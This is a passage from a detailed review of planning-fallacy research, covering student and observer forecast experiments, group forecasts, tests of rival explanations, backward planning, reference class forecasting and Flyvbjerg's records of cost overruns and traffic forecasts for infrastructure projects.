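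In an experiment reported in *Better Plans, Better Outcomes*, Yu, Jiang and Liao (2026) followed 252 computing students through five programming assignments. Before planning three of them, the students saw how many hours an earlier class had spent on the same assignments. On average, the other two assignments took only 0.05 hours longer than planned, while the three with records took 0.37 hours less than planned. But the share of students whose plans were close to what happened, on both hours and difficulty, rose from 48% without the records to 62% with them.

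This result is nearly the reverse of Study 4, where the bias disappeared but the errors stayed the same size. It is weaker evidence, because the assignments with and without records were different, and students reported their own hours after seeing how many hours were normal. The records also didn't help with dates. Students started later than planned with or without records, even though their forecasts of working time were about right.

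### Limits and replications

All four of the 1994 studies used psychology students, and none had more than 123 participants. Study 4 found no sign that linking the past to the present made predictions more accurate, but its groups of about 40 were too small to rule out a modest improvement in absolute error.

Students reported their own finishing times in Studies 2 and 3, sometimes weeks later. A student who remembered their forecast might report a date closer to it, which would hide some of the bias, but memory errors could also exaggerate the bias. The computer log in Study 4 and the coordinator's records in Study 1 don't rely on students' memories, and they also show students finishing late.

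Most of the students had little to lose from a bad forecast. Those in Study 4 got their course credit as long as they met the deadline, and an optimistic date may even have encouraged them to start early. The thesis students were the exception, because a student who hands in a thesis months late can lose a job. Their bias was the largest in days, so low stakes can't fully explain it. But none of the studies paid students for accurate forecasts, and all of them were about finishing dates rather than hours of work or money.

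No one appears to have directly replicated the four studies by repeating the original procedure with new participants. In the explainer for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Buehler calls the planning fallacy "remarkably robust" and writes that it holds across personalities and cultures. For example, conscientious people finish well before procrastinators, but both groups typically underestimate how long they will take. Related studies with other tasks support the general bias, but they don't test whether the particular results of Study 4 would replicate.

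One reason to want that test is that Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, tried to repeat a different study and did not get the same result. In that study, from 2004, students overcame the planning fallacy by listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam.

The closest follow-up to Study 4 is *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020), a dissertation that Buehler supervised. Its first two studies, with 322 participants in total, asked people how much earlier or later than expected they usually finished. This ought to be a stronger hint than asking how close they came to a deadline, because it is about the accuracy of their forecasts. People said they tended to finish slightly later than expected, but being reminded of this didn't make their next forecast any later. That agrees with the recall group in Study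 4 and with a similar result that Buehler and Griffin published in 2003.

Four more studies, with 1,425 participants, tested a fuller procedure based on reference class forecasting. Participants listed several similar projects, recalled how each had turned out compared with their forecast or deadline, and used this to forecast the new one. The bias fell in three of the four studies and disappeared in two, where some groups ended up slightly too pessimistic. But the effects were modest, and participants were not very optimistic to begin with. Across the last three studies, the procedure made forecasts about three quarters of a day later and reduced the bias by about half a day.

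Friesdorf also found that forecasts often did not correlate with the past results people had just listed, even in groups where the procedure worked well. One explanation in the dissertation is that people made a "blunt, uncalibrated adjustment", pushing the date back without using their own record to work out how far. This would also fit Study 4, where forecasts became later on average but no closer to each student's actual finishing time.

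## 1994 to 2012: forecasts by outside observers and by groups

Buehler and colleagues suspected that the planning fallacy disappears when people forecast someone else's work, because people are rarely surprised when a coworker's house renovation takes twice as long as the coworker predicted. To test this, the fifth study in their 1994 paper had 123 new students each predict when one participant from Study 4 would finish the computer assignment.

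### Study 5: observers of the computer assignment

Each observer read about one of the 41 students in Study 4's control group, and each student had three observers. All the observers knew their student's age, sex, major, deadline and own forecast. One group also read the thoughts the student had written down while forecasting, which were mostly plans. Another group read the student's account of how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group read both.

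| | Students themselves | Observers with the plan | Observers with the record | Observers with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (days) | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Actual (days) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Bias (days) | 1.3 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Absolute error (days) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Correlation of forecast and actual | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Finished by forecast date | 29.3% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
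| Forecasters who mentioned possible problems | 9.8% | 58.5% | 34.1% | 36.6% |
| Forecasters who mentioned the student's past work | 2.4% | 4.8% | 73.2% | 65.9% |

The observers forecast 8.5 days on average, which was 1.7 days too long, while the students' own forecasts were 1.3 days too short. The observers' absolute error was also larger, at 2.7 days against 1.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 41 students, the study was too small to rule out that observers were really the worse forecasters.

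More students finished by the observers' dates than by their own, but only because the observers' dates were so late. For observers who saw the record, the figures work out to about 0.35 days of lateness and 2.3 days of earliness per student.

The correlations probably overstate how well informed the observers were. Every observer knew whether the deadline was one week or two, and their forecasts averaged 5.1 days for the short deadline and 11.7 for the long one. Students with the long deadline also took about twice as long, so forecasts based only on the deadline would have correlated fairly well with the actual times. Forecasts by the three observers of the same student were almost uncorrelated (−0.05, presumably after allowing for the deadline), so there is little sign that observers could tell a prompt student from a slow one.

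### Did reading the plan make observers optimistic?

If a detailed plan leads anyone who studies it to underestimate, observers who saw only the plan should have been more optimistic than the rest. They were only slightly more optimistic, predicting 8.0 days against 8.8 for observers who saw only the record. The evidence for even this difference is weak. Buehler and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. By the more usual two-tailed test, a gap this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

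Buehler and colleagues conclude that reading the plans made observers slightly less pessimistic. But the record may instead have made observers more pessimistic, while the plan had almost no effect. Observers who saw both gave an average forecast only 0.1 days lower than those who saw just the record, but 0.7 days higher than those who saw just the plan. A fourth group that saw neither would have helped to settle this.

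Even the observers who saw only the plan predicted later dates than the students did, so the record can't be the whole reason for their pessimism. Of these observers, 59% mentioned possible problems, compared with 10% of the students. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the students were busy working out how to get the assignment done, while the observers were judging whether the student's forecast was credible. The study may have encouraged observers to look for reasons to doubt that forecast by showing it to them before asking for their own. Someone who reads a plan without a date attached might be less suspicious.

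Buehler and colleagues warn that observers will not always be too pessimistic. On average, the observers' forecasts were fairly close to what the students' remembered records implied for each deadline. The forecasts were too pessimistic because the students finished this assignment earlier than usual. If the students had finished later than usual, the same forecasts would have been too optimistic.

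### Observers who believed the story they read

Observers were much easier to sway in a later experiment by Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000). The researchers had 98 Canadian students write a scenario about doing their tax returns. Some had to write that everything went well and they mailed the return on April 2, and others that everything went badly and they mailed it on the deadline, April 30. Another 98 students then each read one scenario and predicted when its writer would actually finish.

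The observers also read the writer's instructions, so they knew that the researchers had chosen the date and the tone. They could therefore learn very little about the writer from the scenario. Even so, observers who read an optimistic scenario predicted the writer would finish 21.6 days before the deadline, and those who read a pessimistic one predicted 6.4 days.

The researchers learned the actual dates for 54 of the writers:

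| Scenario | Observers' forecast (days before deadline) | Actual (days before deadline) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 20.4 | 10.9 |
| Pessimistic | 6.1 | 13.4 |

Observers were about nine days too optimistic after a cheerful scenario and seven days too pessimistic after a gloomy one. These errors nearly cancelled out, so observers as a whole had no significant bias.

One likely reason for the contrast with Study 5 is that the tax observers had neither the writer's own forecast nor a past record. The date in the instructions may also have anchored their forecasts. The writers, who knew their own circumstances, gave similar forecasts whichever scenario they had written.

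Outsiders may also find optimistic plans easier to believe. In another experiment in the same paper, students wrote a best case and a worst case for a coming assignment and gave a finishing date for each. Five raters who didn't know these dates scored the scenarios for plausibility on a ten-point scale. The best cases averaged 7.1 and the worst cases 5.9. But students finished about 0.7 days before the deadline, which was closer to the worst-case dates (0.4 days before) than to the best-case dates (about three days before).

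The raters may have been right about the events. As in Kahneman and Tversky's building example, each setback can be unlikely even when some delay is likely, so a story full of mishaps can be implausible and still end on about the right date. This is a problem for anyone who judges a plan by how believable each part is.

### Watching someone else do a short task

The observers in both experiments predicted dates for a stranger they had only read about. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, instead put two students at the same table and flipped a coin to decide which would do a task while the other watched. The task was either to count out 250 sheets of paper or to find the spelling errors in a one-page story. About half of the 106 pairs estimated the task's duration beforehand, and the rest afterward.

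Before the task, the student about to do it and the student observing made the same kind of error. The paper counting took a median of 7.0 minutes, but those about to do it forecast 5.0 and the observers 4.0. The spelling task took 4.0 minutes, but those about to do it forecast 5.5 and the observers 6.0. The direction of the error depended on the task, and Roy and colleagues found no significant difference in bias or absolute error between the two groups.

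The students doing the task did have one advantage over the observers, because they had some idea of whether they would be faster or slower than other people. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.38 with the actual times, while the observers' correlation was −0.06. The observers' forecasts had a correlation of 0.36 with those of the person they were watching. The pairs therefore partly agreed about who would be quick, but what they agreed on was unrelated to actual speed, so agreement between a planner and a reviewer is not good evidence that a forecast is right.

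Roy and colleagues also reviewed five earlier comparisons. In the 1994 and 2000 experiments, observers predicted later dates than the people doing the work, but the other three studies found no difference in bias. In one of these, by Hinds in 1999, people underestimated how long a novice would need for a task with a cell phone or Lego. In another, by Jørgensen in 2004, people who were going to work on a software project made more accurate predictions than people who were not.

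The difference between working time and completion dates could explain the conflicting results. Roy and colleagues classify the three studies that found no difference, along with their own, as studies of how long a task takes. Observers were less optimistic only when predicting when someone would finish. They may be more willing to allow for procrastination, which delays the completion date without adding to the working time. Task length could also explain the conflict, since most of the studies that found no difference used tasks of under an hour. But Jørgensen's software projects were much longer and still showed no difference in bias, which is some evidence against that explanation.

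### Forecasts made in groups

In three studies, Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005), in *Collaborative planning and prediction*, asked people to forecast when their group would finish a joint project, both individually and after discussing it together. The forecasts made after discussion were more optimistic, even though discussion lets members point out problems that others have missed. In the first two studies the individual forecasts were already too optimistic, so discussion made the bias worse.

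The projects ranged from short laboratory tasks to long assignments. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that two of the studies followed hundreds of business students through group projects, and another used a puzzle. Notes that participants made afterward suggest that discussion had this effect because people in groups concentrated more on reasons for success, such as their own skill or their teammates' apparent ability. People may also have wanted to sound positive in front of the team, which would make the group's forecast more optimistic even if its members privately had doubts.

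Another possibility is that people become more optimistic whenever they think about a project for longer, with or without a group. Messervey (2002), in *The planning fallacy and group predictions*, a master's thesis supervised by Buehler, compared discussion with silent thought and found that discussion still led to more optimistic forecasts in two of the three studies.

Groups are not always optimistic. In the remaining study in the thesis, participants overestimated how long they would need for a puzzle, perhaps because the task was new to them. In the next study, Messervey told participants how long earlier groups had taken and offered them money for finishing quickly, and they tended to underestimate. Because Messervey made both changes at once, we can't tell which one mattered. But it is another case in which people knew how long similar work had taken and still forecast too little time.

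Buehler, Messervey and Griffin suggest collecting individual forecasts and combining them without a discussion. That avoids the extra optimism that discussion produces, but it leaves any bias the members share. Suppose three teammates forecast 10, 12 and 14 days for a job that takes 18. Their average forecast is 12 days, which is 6 days too short, the same as the average of their individual errors.

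Discussion can help when people's errors differ. Minson and colleagues (2011) found that pairs who had to agree on an estimate through discussion were more accurate than individuals. The exception was long-term dance partners who estimated their own performance scores. They shared a bias in their own favor, and discussion didn't make them more accurate. The study didn't cover time estimates, but its results fit the idea that discussion works badly when everyone is wrong in the same direction. Accuracy also improved more when partners asked about the basis for each other's estimates than when they explained their own.

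Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003), in *Software Effort Estimation*, present group discussion more favorably, as a way to reduce the optimism of individual software experts. They combine judgments because some experts are more optimistic than others, and their experiment used experts with different backgrounds. Students planning a joint assignment have more similar information and all want to finish early, so they may be less able to correct each other.

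### Imagining one's own task from the outside

A planner can also try to take an observer's viewpoint without asking anyone else. In third-person imagery, people picture themselves doing a task as a spectator would see them. *Perspectives on Prediction* (2012) reports that this made people think less about optimistic plans and more about possible obstacles, and led to more realistic forecasts. It also weakened the influence of people's motives on their forecasts.

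The shift in what people thought about resembles the difference between students and observers in Study 5. This suggests that observers are less optimistic partly because of how they look at the task, not only because they know less about it. But a later average prediction doesn't mean that each person's prediction is more accurate, as the worst-case dates in the thesis study showed.

The effect may also depend on how people plan. In *Visualizing the future*, Deslauriers found a tendency toward more realistic forecasts with third-person imagery, but only among participants told to form detailed plans. In a second study in the same thesis, Deslauriers found that people naturally have only a slight preference for the first-person viewpoint when they think about future events. If people picture the future from outside nearly half the time, the first-person viewpoint can't be the main cause of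 the planning fallacy.

### When the forecaster is not the planner

Together, the experiments give no reason to expect outsiders to be more accurate than planners. Whether an outsider is too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on the task and on what the outsider has read. Someone scoring an AI agent's steps is also an outsider, so we can't predict the direction of that person's error from the students' optimism about their own assignments alone.

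The observers in Study 5 and the tax experiment also had nothing to gain from an early finish and had no part in making the plan, unlike a manager who has promised the result to a client or an adviser who helped draw up the schedule. The group studies come closest to these cases, because the members made their forecasts together and had a stake in the result. The members were more optimistic after discussion, but they also had to do the work themselves. To separate these influences, an experiment would need to reward some observers for early completion, have others help write the plan, and let neither group do any of the work.

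## 1997 to 2020: tests of rival explanations

People planning a project usually want it done soon, and may forecast an early finish partly for that reason. To test how much this desire affects forecasts, psychologists in the late 1990s paid some people to finish quickly and compared their forecasts with those of people who had nothing to gain from speed.

### Rewards for finishing early

*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) reprints the results of an experiment by Byram (1997) in which 66 people folded an origami figure. They first read the instructions and forecast how long they would take. One group could earn $4 for being as fast as the top quarter of a comparison group, and $2 or $1 for slower times. The others received $3 however long they took.

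| | Forecast (minutes) | Actual (minutes) | Bias (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for speed | 10.1 | 9.8 | −0.3 |
| Reward for speed | 6.7 | 9.8 | 3.1 |

The reward made people expect to finish about a third sooner, but it didn't make them faster. Both groups had read the same instructions, so the inside view can't explain the difference between their forecasts. The inside view may still have played a part, because even the group without the reward was slightly optimistic, with a median forecast of 7.8 minutes and a median time of 8.8.

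Wishful thinking is one explanation for the effect of the reward. Another is that people planned to hurry and overestimated how much hurrying would help. Paying observers if someone else finishes quickly would also help tell these explanations apart, because the observers couldn't plan to work faster.

Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) found a similar pattern among taxpayers. People expecting a refund forecast that they would file 27.6 days before the deadline, but filed 15.2 days before it. The others forecast 16.9 days and filed 12.9 days before it. The refund group therefore expected to file nearly eleven days earlier than the others, but filed only about two days earlier. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since refunds were not randomly assigned.

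The same three psychologists also ran an anagram experiment in which everyone first did timed practice rounds and learned their times. People who could then earn money for speed underestimated their next time by 9%, while the others overestimated theirs by 5%. MacDonald, in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, describes the hypotheses that, in anagram studies like this one, a strong desire to finish quickly should increase the bias and a strong desire to forecast accurately should reduce it.

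The evidence supports the second hypothesis too. According to Brunnermeier and colleagues, people who could earn up to $4 for an accurate forecast expected to take 5.8 minutes and took 5.5. People without that reward expected to take 4.1 minutes and took 5.4. The first group could have earned the money by slowing down to match their forecasts, but they didn't, since they took about as long as the second group. So Kahneman and Tversky's remark that people underestimate even when it costs them does not hold for every task, though the task here was an anagram puzzle, which is much simpler than a project such as repairing a power station.

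### Memory of past tasks

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005), in *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events*, argue that people underestimate how long tasks will take because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. If so, someone who carefully consulted their own experience would still underestimate, as would an outsider relying on memories of similar work. Both would need written records to correct the error. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) later reported that correcting people's memories made their forecasts more accurate.

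Faulty memory can't be the whole explanation, because a reward for speed shortened the forecasts of the people doing anagrams even though they had just learned their practice times. The taxpayers also remembered correctly when they had filed in earlier years, but they expected to be quicker this time.

Griffin and Buehler disputed the memory explanation, and Friesdorf describes the case against it. Some of the longer tasks that Roy and colleagues relied on took only 5 to 15 minutes in one sitting, whereas most studies of the planning fallacy are about projects that people fit around other activities over several days. Remembering how many minutes a task took is different from remembering how close to the deadline you finished it. People also often admit to finishing later than they predicted. In Friesdorf's first study, students said they did so 36% of the time, finished when predicted 39%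 of the time and finished earlier 25% of the time.

Friesdorf's later studies are less favorable to this side of the argument. In the fifth, students in the main control group made a forecast and then recalled how similar projects had gone. They remembered finishing those projects an average of 0.9 days earlier than predicted, but those who reported back had finished the new project 0.7 days later than predicted. That looks like a memory bias, although making an optimistic forecast may have influenced their memories. Students who recalled their past projects before making any forecast remembered finishing slightly late. On the strict definition, someone who sincerely remembers finishing early is underestimating but not committing the planning fallacy.

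In Friesdorf's second study, 169 students imagined a 12-page report due in 14 days, and some of them first read an article about the planning fallacy. Students forecasting for a typical student at their university predicted an average of 10.0 days without the article and 11.9 days with it. Students forecasting for themselves predicted an average of 10.5 days either way. Because the report was imaginary, we can't tell which forecasts were more accurate, but the students apparently applied the article to other people and not to themselves. Students who hadn't read it were no more pessimistic about others than about themselves, which is further evidence that outsiders are not pessimistic by default.

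### Imagining what could go wrong

If people are optimistic because problems never cross their minds, making them imagine problems should help. In the tax experiment by Newby-Clark and colleagues, writing a pessimistic story barely changed people's forecasts for their own returns. Byram found a similar result with people assembling a computer stand, who expected to take 48 minutes and took 76. Neither listing possible surprises nor writing several scenarios made a difference.

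These results are evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which people fail to think of bad outcomes. The people in these experiments thought of some but gave them little weight. The taxpayers may have been reasonable to do so, because the researchers had told them how the story should end.

Connolly and Dean (1997) had more success with a different exercise. Programming students underestimated a task of about 11 hours by 18%. In a second experiment, students first described how similar tasks could take much longer or much less time than planned, and the underestimate disappeared. Perhaps this worked because the students thought about similar tasks, which is close to taking the outside view, instead of inventing mishaps for the task at hand.

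Reminding people of parts of the work they have overlooked also lengthens their forecasts. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which people expected to take eight and a half minutes to format a document, or about 13 minutes if the researchers had reminded them of details such as italics and special characters. In another study, forecasts were 10% too low on average for projects that used checklists and 38% too low for projects that didn't. Teams that use checklists may be more careful in other ways, so the checklists probably don't explain the whole difference.

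### Forecasts that other people see

People may also promise early dates to make a good impression. Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone (2006) found no optimistic bias when people made their forecasts anonymously. If that holds generally, many forecasts in other studies may have been partly meant to impress. However, the students in Study 2 of the 1994 paper were no more careful when they knew the researchers would check.

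People are also optimistic when they have hardly anyone to impress. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) recruited adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked about projects such as renovating a bathroom. On average, the 125 who finished their projects had expected to finish 3.3 days before their deadline but finished 2.2 days before it. They weren't completely anonymous, because they had given an email address, but no teacher or colleague was waiting for the result. A wish to look good probably adds to the bias in some settings without being its main cause.

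An outsider can have the same motive. A reviewer who gives an estimate in front of the planner may well choose an earlier completion date than one who writes it down in private.

### Optimism that makes people feel better

The economist Brunnermeier and colleagues propose that some optimism is worth having because it makes the present more pleasant. In their model, a person does a job over two days. The unpleasantness of a day's work is half the square of the amount done, so spreading the work evenly is best. On the first day, the person suffers from that day's work and from the thought of the next day's. A person who believes that little work is left has an easier first day but leaves too much for the second.

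Suppose each half of a job needs six hours. A realist works six hours each day. The unpleasantness is 18 for the first day's work, 18 for dreading the second day's work and 18 for doing it, or 54 in total. An optimist believes the second half needs only two hours, so expects eight hours of work in total and does four on the first day. The unpleasantness that day is 8 for the work and 8 for dreading the four hours the optimist expects to remain. Eight hours actually remain, and working them on the second day adds 32. The total is 48, so the optimist is better off overall despite a much worse second day.

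A belief of two hours gives the lowest total in this example. In general, the best belief about the second half is (1 − δ)/(3 + δ) times the true amount, where δ is how much the memory of the first day's work still matters on the second day. In this example the memory doesn't matter at all, so δ is 0 and the best belief is a third of the true amount. If the memory matters fully, δ is 1 and the best belief is that no work remains.

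The model fits several findings. In the model, rewards for speed increase the bias and rewards for accuracy reduce it. The model also implies that people will set themselves deadlines to keep work from piling up, but that these deadlines won't be strict enough. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) gave people three proofreading exercises to do over three weeks. Those who set their own deadlines did better than those with only a final deadline, but worse than those with evenly spaced deadlines.

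This is weak support, because Brunnermeier and colleagues tested the model against results that already existed, and simple wishful thinking would also explain the effects of rewards. The model also predicts that people will underestimate the amount of work, but on average the adults studied by Wiese and colleagues did not. They forecast 17.4 hours of work and reported 17.3, yet finished about a day late.

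An observer doesn't have to do the work, so under the model they have no reason to be optimistic. An observer who looks forward to the finished product might still enjoy expecting it early, but the model doesn't cover that case.

### Short tasks, long tasks and completion dates

None of these explanations predicts that people will allow too much time, but they often do for short tasks. The review by Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie includes these examples:

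| Task | Actual time | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a stamp | 0.7 minutes | 174% too long |
| Sorting a deck of cards | 0.9 minutes | 245% too long |
| Finding a library book | 4.2 minutes | 141% too long |
| Proofreading a six-page essay | 11.5 minutes | 30% too long |
| Assembling a computer stand | 76 minutes | 36% too short |
| Programming assignment | about 11 hours | 18% too short |

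The proofreading figure may be too high. The participants knew that the experiment would last an hour, and 43 of the 50 gave forecasts for its five tasks that added up to the full hour.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, whose book draws on their 2012 review, also report that people are more likely to overestimate small tasks than large ones. This can happen without optimism or pessimism. Suppose someone forecasts an hour for each of ten similar jobs, and five take 30 minutes while the other five take 90. The forecasts are right on average, but if a researcher sorts the jobs by how long they took, the person seems to overestimate short jobs and underestimate long ones. Part of the pattern in the table could have a similar cause, if people who are unsure how long a task will take guess closer to the length of a typical task.

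Estimates depend on experience as well as on the length of the task. Boltz, Kupperman and Dunne (1998) asked pianists to estimate how long they would take to play a piece lasting about three minutes. The pianists overestimated by 48% when they had only recently learned the piece and by 11% when they knew it well. After about 35 hours of practice, they underestimated by 19%, so more experience did not steadily make their estimates more accurate.

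So a technique that lengthens forecasts will make them more accurate for some tasks and less accurate for others. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe two experiments in which people forecast how long office tasks would take, either one by one or all together. In both, the separate forecasts added up to more time. People in the first experiment tended to allow too much time, and separate forecasts increased the overestimate from 2–5% to about 10%. People in the second tended to allow too little, and separate forecasts reduced the underestimate from 13% and 26% to 0% and 8%.

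Forecasts of completion dates are more consistently optimistic, and the study by Wiese and colleagues suggests that late starts are one reason. Participants started work 0.7 days later than they had forecast and finished 1.1 days later. Much of the delay therefore arose before they started work, which would explain how they could forecast their hours correctly and still finish later than they expected.

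### Planning backward from the goal

Project managers often recommend planning backward, from the finished project through each step to the present. Wiese and colleagues tested this advice in four experiments, in which participants planned backward, forward or in any order they liked.

Backward planning led to later forecasts every time. Students who imagined getting ready for a date expected to have 31 minutes to spare if they planned backward, compared with 43 and 45 minutes in the other two groups. Students with real projects due within a month expected to finish 2.8 days before the deadline if they planned backward, compared with 3.9 and 4.0 days in the other groups.

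Only the fourth experiment, the one with adults recruited online, recorded when people finished:

| | Backward | Forward | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (days before deadline) | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Actual (days before deadline) | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Bias (days) | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The bias almost disappeared among backward planners, who predicted later finishes than the others and also finished earlier. The earlier finishes account for roughly half of the reduction in bias, but Wiese and colleagues attribute the reduction to more realistic forecasts and write that backward planning had no corresponding effect on when people finished. Among people who finished their projects, neither difference was statistically significant by a two-tailed test, so we can't really tell from this experiment which one mattered.

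The forecasts remained a poor guide to individual projects. Across all three groups, people who forecast finishing a day earlier than someone else finished only about 0.3 days earlier. It is also unclear why backward planning works. In the first two experiments, people who planned backward expected more obstacles, but in the two experiments with real projects they didn't.

### Reference classes for personal projects

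In the full version of Friesdorf's reference class procedure, participants made a first forecast and then recalled five or six similar projects. The survey software showed them how much later or earlier than they had predicted they finished those projects on average, with instructions to adjust the forecast accordingly unless they had better information.

| Study | Participants | Forecast, control | Forecast, reference class | Bias, control | Bias, reference class |
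|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Students | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | US adults | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| 6 | US adults | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

Forecasts are given in days before the deadline, so a smaller number means a later date. The bias figures cover only people who finished and answered a second survey. The reference class figures for Study 6 combine four versions of the procedure. The table leaves out Study 5 because a software error lost the forecasts of everyone who went through the full procedure.

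Forecasts were later in every case, but the reduction in bias in Study 3 could easily have been due to chance. Friesdorf had expected that recalling lateness relative to one's own predictions would work better than recalling it relative to deadlines, because it shows directly how wrong the predictions were. Recalling lateness relative to predictions led to significantly later forecasts in Study 3 but not in Study 4.

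Study 4 had the largest reduction in bias, but reference class forecasting probably wasn't the reason. Participants remembered finishing past projects 0.8 days earlier than predicted, so following the instructions would have meant moving their forecasts earlier, but they moved them about half a day later. Friesdorf suggests that they may have misread the average or been influenced by the example in the instructions, which was about finishing late. They also finished a full day earlier than the control group, which accounts for more than half of the reduction.

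In Study 6, finishing times didn't differ significantly, so the improvement came mainly from the forecasts. But the two control groups combined were 0.44 days too optimistic on average, and the reference class groups were 0.42 days too pessimistic, so the average error changed direction and stayed almost the same size. The share of people who finished by their forecast date rose from 61% to 72%, which was not quite significant. Forecasts had almost no correlation with finishing times in the group that went through the full procedure (0.09), compared with correlations of 0.33 to 0.50 in the other groups.

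A person can also reduce the bias by making an optimistic forecast come true. Koole and van 't Spijker (2000) had people decide in advance when and where they would work on a task. Their forecasts became more optimistic, but they started sooner, had fewer interruptions and ended up with less bias. The early finishes in Study 4 and among the backward planners may have happened in a similar way. Someone judging another person's plan can't start that person's work earlier, so this kind of method would not improve the judge's forecast.

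## 2002 to 2023: Flyvbjerg's records of cost overruns in large projects

Experiments with students can show that people underestimate, but not how wrong the estimates are for a railway that takes ten years to build. Measuring that requires comparing the original estimates with the final accounts of many finished projects. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg, then at Aalborg University in Denmark, and his coauthors Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl published the first large comparison, which covered 258 transport projects. The database that grew out of it now holds more than 16,000 projects, from power plants to Olympic Games.

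### The 258 transport projects

Flyvbjerg and colleagues spent four years looking for projects with records of both estimated and actual cost. Such records are scarce because public accounts rarely track a project's total cost over many budget years. They found 343 projects and dropped 85. For 46 of these, the "actual" cost dated from before construction had finished. For another 27, they couldn't establish that the figures were reliable. The other 12 were completed before 1915, too early for good price indices. The remaining 258 projects are in 20 countries, opened between 1927 and 1998, and cost between $1.5 million and $8.5 billion each.

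The researchers usually measured overruns against the estimate made at the time of the decision to build. When that estimate no longer existed, they used the nearest one available. This was usually a later estimate, which tends to make the overrun look smaller.

| Project type | Average overrun | Standard deviation | Number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 | 167 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 | 33 |
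| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 | 58 |
| All | 28% | 39 | 258 |

Of the 258 projects, 86% cost more than estimated. If overestimates had been as common as underestimates, the figure would have been about 50%. The underestimates were also larger than the overestimates.

The overall average of 28% depends on the mix of projects, since roads make up about two thirds of the sample. With equal numbers of each type, the average would be 33%. The researchers write that pooling the three types is strictly not appropriate.

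The standard deviation measures how widely projects scatter around the average. For bridges and tunnels it is nearly twice the average, so 34% is a poor prediction for any single bridge. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, argues that the size of the underestimate varies so much between projects that a worse project can rank above a better one because its estimate is further off. He is replying to the argument that the best projects will still come out on top if all estimates are too low by the same margin.

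The researchers included whatever projects they could get reliable data for, so the 258 projects are not a random sample. They think the true overruns are larger than their figures, because managers of badly overrun projects have reason to keep their accounts private. Their one partial check was a set of Swedish road projects from the national auditor, where selective reporting didn't seem to be a problem. These projects had significantly higher overruns than the road projects as a whole. But this evidence comes from a single country, and Swedish roads may have overrun more for other reasons.

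Overruns did not detectably shrink over the seventy years. The size of the overrun was not significantly related to the year of the decision (known for 111 projects) or the year of completion (known for 246). Overruns varied so much between projects that the tests could probably have missed a slow improvement of a few percentage points per decade. But the results make it unlikely that better estimating methods had solved the problem by the 1990s.

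Each year of delay after the decision to build added 4.64 percentage points to the cost overrun, according to a separate analysis that Flyvbjerg describes in the 2005 paper. For an $8 billion project, that is about $370 million a year.

### Traffic forecasts for railways and roads

The case for a new railway also depends on how many people will use it. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic in the first year of operation for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries.

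| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in the analysis | 25 | 183 |
| Actual traffic compared with forecast | 51.4% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Standard deviation | 28.1 | 44.3 |
| Forecasts wrong by more than 20% | 84% | 50% |

Rail forecasts were strongly biased upward. Passenger numbers were on average about half of what planners had forecast, and none of the 25 lines exceeded its forecast by more than 20%. Road forecasts had little bias but large errors in both directions. About 28% of roads carried over 20% more traffic than forecast, and 21% carried over 20% less.

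The rail figures leave out two German lines that the researchers treated as statistical outliers. Including them reduces the average shortfall from 51.4% to 39.5%, which implies that the two lines carried roughly twice as many passengers as forecast. The smaller figure still shows a large bias, and it is probably the better guide to how rail forecasts turn out on average, because lines that do much better than expected are part of the record.

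Errors in traffic forecasts are expensive in either direction. Planners of Bangkok's Skytrain, an elevated railway, forecast 2.5 times the traffic it got, so its platforms are too long for its trains and many carriages stand unused in the depot. In Britain, the National Audit Office found roads that were too small because their traffic forecasts were too low. Widening a busy road costs much more than building it wide enough in the first place.

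Rail forecasts did not improve over the thirty years of the study, and road forecasts seemed to get worse toward the end. Much of the worsening came from Denmark, where the average error grew from 3% to 55% between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. Traffic had fallen there after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, and forecasters adjusted their models as if the decline would last. When traffic boomed in the 1980s, their forecasts were far too low. The forecasters had used past outcomes, but from an unusual period.

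### From transport to power plants and Olympic Games

By 2012 the transport data had grown to 806 projects, according to *Geographical Variation in Project Cost Performance* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and Buhl, 2012). By 2021 the database included 264 rail projects with an average overrun of 40% and 869 roads with an average of 24%. Those averages are close to the 2002 figures of 45% and 20%, although the database had more than four times as many rail projects and more than five times as many roads. The 2002 figures were therefore probably not due to chance in a small sample, though the same research group selected the projects throughout.

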